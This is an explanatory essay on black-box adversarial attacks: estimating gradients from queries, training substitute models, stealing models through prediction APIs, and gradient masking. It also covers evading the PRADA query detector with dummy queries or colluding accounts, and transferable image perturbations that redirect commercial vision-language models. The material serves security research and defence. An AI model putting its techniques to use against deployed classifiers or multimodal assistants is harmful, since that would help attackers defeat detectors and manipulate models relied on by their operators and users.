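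If the service returns probabilities, an attacker can estimate the target's own gradient. The simplest way is to nudge one pixel up and down, see how the probability changes, and repeat for every pixel. That takes 2 × 784 = 1,568 queries for one gradient on an MNIST image. Bhagoji and colleagues used such estimates to take 40 small steps per image, which required 62,720 queries, and fooled all four MNIST networks every time at $\varepsilon = 0.3$. Examples transferred from one of these networks fooled the other three at best 79.5% to 89.8% of the time. By estimating the gradient for groups of pixels at once, Bhagoji's team reduced single-step attacks to 200 to 800 queries per image.

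For a colour photograph of 299 by 299 pixels, the pixel-by-pixel method would need 536,406 queries for a single gradient. Ilyas and colleagues instead add random noise $u_i$ to the whole image and subtract the same noise, and average the differences:

$$\nabla P(y|x) \approx \frac{1}{2n\sigma} \sum_{i=1}^{n} u_i \left[ P(y|x + \sigma u_i) - P(y|x - \sigma u_i) \right]$$

Here $P(y|x)$ is the probability of the class the attacker wants, $\sigma$ sets the strength of the noise and $n$ is the number of noise patterns. They tested this on an ImageNet classifier with randomly chosen target classes and $\varepsilon = 0.05$. They also adapted it for attackers who see less of the output:

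| What the attacker sees | Success rate | Median queries per image |
|---|---|---|
| All class probabilities | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| Top label and its probability | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| Top label only | 90% | 2.7 million |

With only labels, the attack must estimate how close an image is to the target class by testing how often the image keeps the target label after small random changes, which is why it needs so many queries. They also fooled the Cloud Vision API itself, which labelled a picture of skiers "dog" with a score of 91%.

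These attacks work on harder tasks than Papernot's and don't depend on transfer. But they require new queries for every image, while a trained substitute can generate any number of examples without more queries. An attacker who sees only labels, wants many examples and will accept any wrong answer therefore still needs fewer queries with a substitute.

### Defences that only hide the gradients

The substitute attack also exposed a weakness in how researchers tested defences. A defender can make a model's gradients tiny or useless without correcting the model's mistakes, which Papernot and colleagues call gradient masking. FGSM then fails when run directly on the model, but an attacker can still find the same mistakes by using gradients from a substitute.

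The defences they tested included Papernot's own, defensive distillation, which trains one network and then trains a second on the first one's probabilities instead of the plain labels. During both rounds of training, the defender divides the logits by a number called the temperature, then resets it to 1 when the model goes into use. This makes the second network's output almost flat around the training images, so its gradients there are very small. On MNIST, at temperatures of 5, 10 and 100, distillation protected the network against direct FGSM, but examples from an ordinary substitute still fooled it.

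They also tested adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples to the training data. Google's service didn't allow this to be done properly, since the defender has to make new examples throughout training. As a rough version, the team added a large batch of examples to the data and had Google train a new model. A new substitute still fooled it 94.2% of the time after three rounds and 100% after six. They then trained a model locally, making new FGSM examples at every step:

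| $\varepsilon$ in training | $\varepsilon$ in the attack | FGSM directly on the model | FGSM through a substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.3 | 10.12% | 38.54% |
| 0.15 | 0.4 | 43.29% | 71.25% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.91% | 1.31% |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 29.56% | 10.30% |

In the first two rows, the attacker does better without access to the model. This should never happen with a good white-box attack, because someone who has the model can also train a substitute. It means that direct FGSM failed because it lacked useful gradients, and that the 10.12% figure made the model look safer than it was. Training at 0.3 did stop substitute attacks of the same size, but these were all single-step attacks. Bhagoji and colleagues found that their multi-step attacks still beat models with this kind of training more than 70% of the time. Models trained on multi-step examples held up much better.

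Carlini and Wagner broke defensive distillation later in 2016, in the same paper that compared JSMA with their own attacks. They computed gradients from the logits, which distillation doesn't flatten, and fooled distilled networks every time without training a substitute model. They also recommended that anyone proposing a defence make high-confidence adversarial examples on an undefended model and show that these don't transfer to the defended one.

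In 2018, Anish Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences accepted at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients, their broader term for the same weakness. They broke six of the seven completely and the other partly. One of their warning signs is a black-box attack that beats a white-box one, as in the table above. Transfer attacks have since become a routine check on new defences. Passing the check is only weak evidence that a defence works, since the attack may have failed because the substitute was a poor match.

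### Stealing the model itself

While Papernot's team was training rough copies, another group was trying to make exact ones. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, used the probabilities that most services returned. For a logistic regression with two classes, weights $w$ and constant $\beta$, the probability $p$ for an input $x$ satisfies

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = w \cdot x + \beta$$

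Each query therefore gives one linear equation. A model with $d$ inputs has $d + 1$ unknowns, so $d + 1$ queries are enough to solve for the whole model. Tramèr and colleagues copied a ten-class digit model on Amazon with 650 queries, which took 70 seconds and cost 7 cents. Their copy agreed with the original on every input they tested. Like Papernot's team, they attacked a model they had trained in their own account.

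Hiding the probabilities means an attacker needs more queries to copy a model, but doesn't prevent copying. With labels only, Tramèr and colleagues needed up to 100 times as many queries, or 65,000 for the digit model. For small neural networks, they used 108,200 queries on average to reach 99.16% agreement on test data. Papernot's team settled for about 80% agreement and needed 2,000 queries for a much larger substitute. That is enough agreement to fool the model, though the substitute would be a poor replacement for the paid service.

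The extraction paper won a Test of Time Award at the USENIX Security conference in August 2026. In the University of Toronto's *Thomas Ristenpart receives USENIX Security Test of Time Award*, co-author Ristenpart connects the paper to proprietary systems such as Claude and ChatGPT, whose owners spend heavily on training and want to keep the parameters secret.

### Spotting the queries

Papernot's augmentation leaves a pattern that a service can detect, because every synthetic image is a fixed step from an earlier one. With $\lambda = 0.1$ and 784 pixels, the Euclidean distance between them is 0.1 × √784 = 2.8 before clipping, whereas the distances between ordinary customers' images vary smoothly. PRADA, a detector built by Juuti and colleagues, measures the distance from each new query to the nearest earlier query with the same label, and raises an alarm when these distances stray too far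 from a normal distribution. It detected Papernot's attack after 120 queries on MNIST and 430 on traffic signs, soon after the attacker moved from seeds to synthetic images. At suitable settings, it raised no false alarms.

An attacker can hide the pattern with dummy queries. Juuti and colleagues needed 14,274 of them to conceal 1,600 real ones on MNIST, or about nine for each real one, but the total would still cost under $2 at Amazon's 2016 price. Papernot and colleagues had suggested spreading the queries over several colluding users. PRADA analyzes each customer's queries separately and runs no test until it has more than 100 distances, so an attacker could make 100 queries from each of eight accounts and train a substitute on all 800 without being detected.

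Later copying attacks don't leave this pattern. Knockoff Nets, for example, queries the target with ordinary images from other datasets. *D-ADD* (2025) reports that PRADA works against Jacobian-based augmentation but is unsuitable for these newer attacks. Some services instead distort the probabilities they return while keeping the top label correct. This offers almost no protection against an attacker who uses only the label, as Papernot's team did.

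## When do adversarial examples carry over to other models, and what should defenders assume?

An attacker who uses a substitute relies on its adversarial examples also fooling the target. Papernot and colleagues defined this formally in the May 2016 report. Take a set of images $X$, a model $f$ on which the attacker builds the examples, and a second model $f'$. If $\delta_x$ is the perturbation that fools $f$ on image $x$, the number of examples that transfer is

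$$\Omega_X(f, f') = \left|\{x \in X : f'(x) \neq f'(x + \delta_x)\}\right|$$

This counts the images whose label changes on the second model. In their experiments, they calculate transfer rates slightly differently, as the share of altered images that the second model gets wrong, including any it got wrong before the attack.

### Some kinds of model share more mistakes than others

The 2016 study compared five techniques on MNIST: neural networks, logistic regression, support vector machines (which separate classes by the widest possible margin), decision trees (chains of yes-or-no tests) and nearest neighbours (which copy the label of the most similar training images). For each technique, the team trained five models on separate sets of 10,000 images and tried each model's adversarial examples on the other four. Examples transferred between logistic regressions more than 94% of the time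 and between neural networks at least 49% of the time. They transferred less often between models of the other three types.

To test transfer between techniques, the team trained five models, one of each kind, on 50,000 images and added an ensemble in which the five vote. The decision tree misclassified between 47.20% and 89.29% of the examples, depending on which model they were made for, while the neural network misclassified between 0.82% and 38.27%. Both ranges include examples made for the model itself, so the top figures may overstate transfer. The ensemble misclassified at most 44.14%, on examples made for the logistic regression. The support vector machine misclassified 91.43% of those examples and the decision tree 87.42%, so voting couldn't help much.

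The examples made for the decision tree aren't directly comparable to the others. Their perturbations had an average L1 size of 1.05%, compared with 11.5% for the others, because the team couldn't adjust the decision-tree attack to match. The low transfer from the tree may just be due to the smaller perturbations.

Papernot and colleagues concluded that adversarial examples transfer strongly but unevenly between machine learning techniques. I would emphasize the unevenness, since most of the examples crafted on models using other techniques did not transfer to the neural network.

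JSMA's sparse examples also transfer, but only when the attack changes many more pixels than it normally needs to. In the black-box paper, Papernot and colleagues kept JSMA running after it had fooled the substitute, until it had changed a fixed share of the pixels. On average, 14.70% of the examples transferred when 7.14% of the pixels were changed, and 55.53% transferred when 28.57% (224 pixels) were changed. People in the earlier reading test often misread digits with that much distortion, so some of these examples had probably stopped being adversarial in the strict sense.

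### Do the two models' gradients agree?

Since FGSM uses only the signs of the gradient, Papernot and colleagues proposed that examples transfer because the substitute's signs are correlated with the target's, and tested this with a chi-square statistic:

$$\chi^2 = \sum_i \frac{(r_i N - p_i q_i N)^2}{p_i q_i N}$$

Here $N$ is the number of images, $p_i$ is the share of them for which the substitute's gradient is positive at pixel $i$, $q_i$ is that share for the target, and $r_i$ is the share for which both are positive. If the substitute's and target's signs were independent, $r_i$ would be close to $p_i q_i$ and the score would be low. Two random sets of signs scored 596. The substitutes scored between 61,403 and 88,813, so their signs are not independent of the target's.

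But the score can be huge even when the models agree only loosely. Suppose that at each pixel, each model's gradient is positive for half of 10,000 images, and both are positive for 30% of the images instead of the 25% expected by chance. The signs then match only 60% of the time, yet the score is 78,400. Because the formula squares the difference, signs that regularly disagreed would also raise the score.

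The score also did not predict which substitute would work best. The substitute with the same design as the target had the lowest score, 61,403, but its adversarial examples transferred most often (75.74%). Those from the substitute with the highest score transferred 61.17% of the time. The team's plots of where the signs matched were more informative. Matches were concentrated on the pixels that matter for recognising each digit, and substitutes whose examples transferred less often had fewer pixels where the signs often matched.

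It makes sense that the location matters. If $g$ is the substitute's gradient and $h$ the target's, an FGSM step changes the target's error by about

$$\varepsilon \sum_i \text{sign}(g_i)\, h_i$$

Each matching sign raises the target's error in proportion to the size of $h_i$, and each wrong sign lowers it. In the three-pixel classifier from earlier, with weights 4, −3 and 2, a step of 0.1 with all the signs right lowers the score by 0.9. The score falls by 0.5 if only the third sign is wrong, and by just 0.1 if only the first is wrong, in which case the image keeps its label.

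In *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2019) derived a more general version. For a perturbation of Euclidean length $\varepsilon$ along the substitute's gradient, the target's error rises by about $\varepsilon \|h\| \cos\theta$, where $h$ is the target's gradient and $\theta$ is the angle between the two gradients. Transfer therefore depends on both how sensitive the target is and how closely the gradients align. They also found that examples from simpler, smoother substitutes tended to transfer better.

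This still doesn't explain why separately trained models should have similar gradients. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed that images contain patterns that really predict the label but that a tiny perturbation can reverse. People don't notice these "non-robust features", but any model trained for accuracy will tend to learn them. To test this, they altered images so that a network misclassified them, relabelled them with the wrong class, and trained a new network on them. The training set looked mislabelled to a person, but the new network still classified more than 60% of ordinary CIFAR-10 test images correctly, so the perturbations must have contained useful information about the classes.

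I find this the most convincing explanation of why transfer is so common, but it doesn't cover every adversarial example. Preetum Nakkiran replied in *Adversarial Examples Are Just Bugs, Too* (2019) by constructing examples that barely transfer and from which a new network learns nothing useful.

Researchers have more recently tried to separate the part of a perturbation that models share from the part specific to one model. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction*, made perturbations using random noise or a blurry average of many images instead of a real picture. These perturbations still fooled the model they came from when added to real pictures. They lost more of their effect than ordinary perturbations did on models of a different design, and kept more of it on a related model.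 So an attack can succeed on a substitute model largely by exploiting that model's own quirks, and the attacker can't tell this from the substitute alone.

### Where transfer breaks down

The early black-box attacks aimed only for a wrong label, whichever it was. Making another model give a specific wrong label is much harder. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, found that untargeted examples transferred easily between ImageNet models, but that targeted ones almost never kept the chosen label. Building each example against several models at once made targeted examples transfer more often, and some of the resulting examples also worked on Clarifai, a commercial image service.

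Real services also behave differently from laboratory models. In *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022) ran a large test on major cloud platforms and found that no substitute design was best overall. Simple substitutes didn't reliably help either, contrary to what Demontis's team had found in the laboratory. An attacker who can't check the result on the target therefore has no dependable rule for choosing a substitute.

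The clearest failure of transfer was between vision-language models, which take images and text and reply in text. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2024), Schaeffer and colleagues used more than 40 open models to test images optimised to control what a model writes. The images worked on the models they were optimised against but almost never on others, even when the team optimised against several models together. Partial transfer appeared only between near-identical models, such as versions of one model saved at different points in training.

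Strong defences also reduce transfer. On ImageNet, even the most advanced black-box attacks perform poorly against fairly simple adversarially trained models. Models hardened against strong white-box attacks also resist black-box ones better, so defenders don't need a separate defence for each. Transfer also depends on whether the substitute is about as robust as the target.

Many papers miss these limits because they test on easy targets. In *SoK*, Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) found that almost every transfer attack they tested approached 100% success against standard ImageNet models when the perturbation was large enough. Halving the perturbation limit to 8/255 of the pixel range brought some below 60%. They also found that success on the target often kept rising long after an attack had fooled every local model, so an attacker who stops as soon as the local models are fooled will often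 underestimate what the attack can do.

### Current multimodal models

Many vision-language models contain an image encoder, which turns a picture into numbers that the language model can use. Some developers take this encoder from a public model, so an attacker may already have part of the target. In *Grounding-Driven Attack*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) measured how much that helps the attacker. They built perturbations on four public encoders, without querying the target, and tested them on LLaVA, an open model. They counted an attack as successful if another AI model judged that LLaVA's caption no longer fitted the original picture.

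| Encoder used as the substitute | Success against LLaVA |
|---|---|
| CLIP-L/14, which LLaVA itself uses | 55.4% |
| CLIP-B/16, a smaller relative | 36.6% |
| SigLIP | 34.2% |
| DINOv2-B | 19.6% |

Keeping the encoder secret therefore offers some protection against an attacker who has to guess, but a 19.6% success rate is too high for a defender to rely on secrecy.

Zhang and colleagues attribute poor transfer partly to models relying on different regions of the same picture. I doubt that this is the full explanation, given their own measurements. They took the 20% of image patches that mattered most to each model, then divided the number of patches two models shared by the number that mattered to either. The result for LLaVA and CLIP-L/14 was 0.112, almost exactly what two random selections would give (0.04/0.36, or 0.111), even though CLIP-L/14 was by far the best substitute.

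Commercial models are harder to attack but still vulnerable. With a single substitute model, the attack succeeded at most about 20% of the time on GPT-4o and Gemini, even with twice the usual perturbation. When Zhang and colleagues combined three public encoders and varied the input during the attack, success rose to 80.0% on GPT-4o, 66.8% on Gemini 2.0 Flash and 81.7% on GPT-5.4. Their standard perturbation limit of 8/255 is about a tenth of the $\varepsilon$ of 0.3 used against Amazon and Google in 2016. These success rates depend on AI judges, which is a weakness, but four of the judges agreed with one another about 90% of the time on a sample of 100 captions.

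Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Attack to Fool Them All*, made models describe a scene chosen by the attacker. Targeted attacks like this mostly failed in 2017. This one succeeded 77.1% of the time on average across ten commercial models, compared with 36.2% and 44.0% for two earlier methods using the same substitute models. Its success rate was 77.2% on GPT-5.4, 81.6% on Claude 4.6 and 80.9% on Gemini 3.1. Having the models reason for longer did not reliably prevent the attack and sometimes made its effect stronger.

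Nie and colleagues suggest that models with different designs represent image content in similar ways, and not only in the encoder's last layer, which was the only layer most earlier attacks used. This could also explain why Schaeffer's team had so little success two years earlier. Changing what a model recognizes in an image exploits something many models share, while controlling the exact text it writes may depend much more on the particular language model. This explanation remains unsettled, but defenders shouldn't take the 2024 failure as evidence that image attacks in general don't transfer.

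### Secrecy stops counting as protection

If adversarial examples built on another model can fool a model, hiding its parameters can't be the main defence. Cryptographers have long followed Kerckhoffs's principle that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works. Carlini, Athalye, Papernot and colleagues (2019) applied this principle to machine learning in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, their advice on testing defences. A defender may still keep the parameters private, but should test the model as if the attacker had them.

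Once secrecy no longer separated safe models from unsafe ones, researchers needed a finer description of black-box attackers than "doesn't know the model". Suya and colleagues reviewed 164 attacks and sorted them by four questions:

| Question | Possible answers |
|---|---|
| Can the attacker query the target before the real attack? | No, or yes |
| What does the target return? | The label, scores for the top few classes, or all scores |
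| How closely does the attacker's data match the training data? | Not at all, partly, or completely |
| How much data does the attacker have? | Too little to train a useful model, or enough |

This improves on the 2015 chart, which put access and data on a single scale. Suya and colleagues cite both of Papernot's black-box papers as attacks that train a substitute model on synthetic data, using labels only and a small amount of closely matching data.

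Of the new chart's 24 combinations, 12 had no published attack. These include every case in which the attacker has plenty of data that only partly matches the target's, which Suya and colleagues consider perhaps the most realistic situation.

The US non-profit MITRE lists "black-box transfer" in ATLAS, its catalogue of attacks on AI systems, and has a separate entry for training a proxy model on the target's outputs. Both entries describe what Papernot's team did, but MITRE may not have got the idea from them.

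The link is clearer at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its guide to attack terminology, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), discusses transferability and cites Papernot's substitute training as an example. A new NIST draft (2026), released on 9 November and open for comment until 18 December, focuses on attacks on AI agents but still classifies attackers by their goals, capabilities and knowledge. That scheme isn't Papernot's alone, since Biggio's team had described attackers in much the same terms in 2013.

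### Do real attackers bother?

All of this assumes that attackers are willing to compute gradients, which Apruzzese and colleagues (2022) dispute in "Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients". They looked at phishing pages that had got past a commercial detector and found simple tricks, such as cropping or blurring a company's logo. They also point out that a deployed model is usually one part of a larger system with other checks, so an attacker may need to do more than fool the model, or may not need to fool it at all.

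The best-known criminal case in ATLAS fits their argument. Two people in China beat the facial recognition on a government tax system and collected about $77 million through fake invoices. They bought photographs of other people, turned them into video and fed it to the system through modified phones, which required no substitute model.

The best reply is that attackers use the easiest method that works. If cropping a logo gets a page past the detector, nobody needs to train a substitute, but that is little evidence of what attackers will do once the detector catches cropped logos. The list of known attacks also leaves out any that fooled a detector without being noticed. Neither point shows that gradient-based attacks are common, though, and I think Apruzzese's team is right about what most defenders today should fix first.

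Substitutes have worked against a real security product at least once. In 2019, security researchers Will Pearce and Nick Landers noticed that Proofpoint's email filter left its scores in the headers of the messages it processed. They used those scores to train a copy of the filter, then used the copy to find words that would help a malicious email get through. The flaw is listed as CVE-2019-20634. Their task was easier than the one Papernot's team had set itself, because they had the filter's scores as well as its verdicts.
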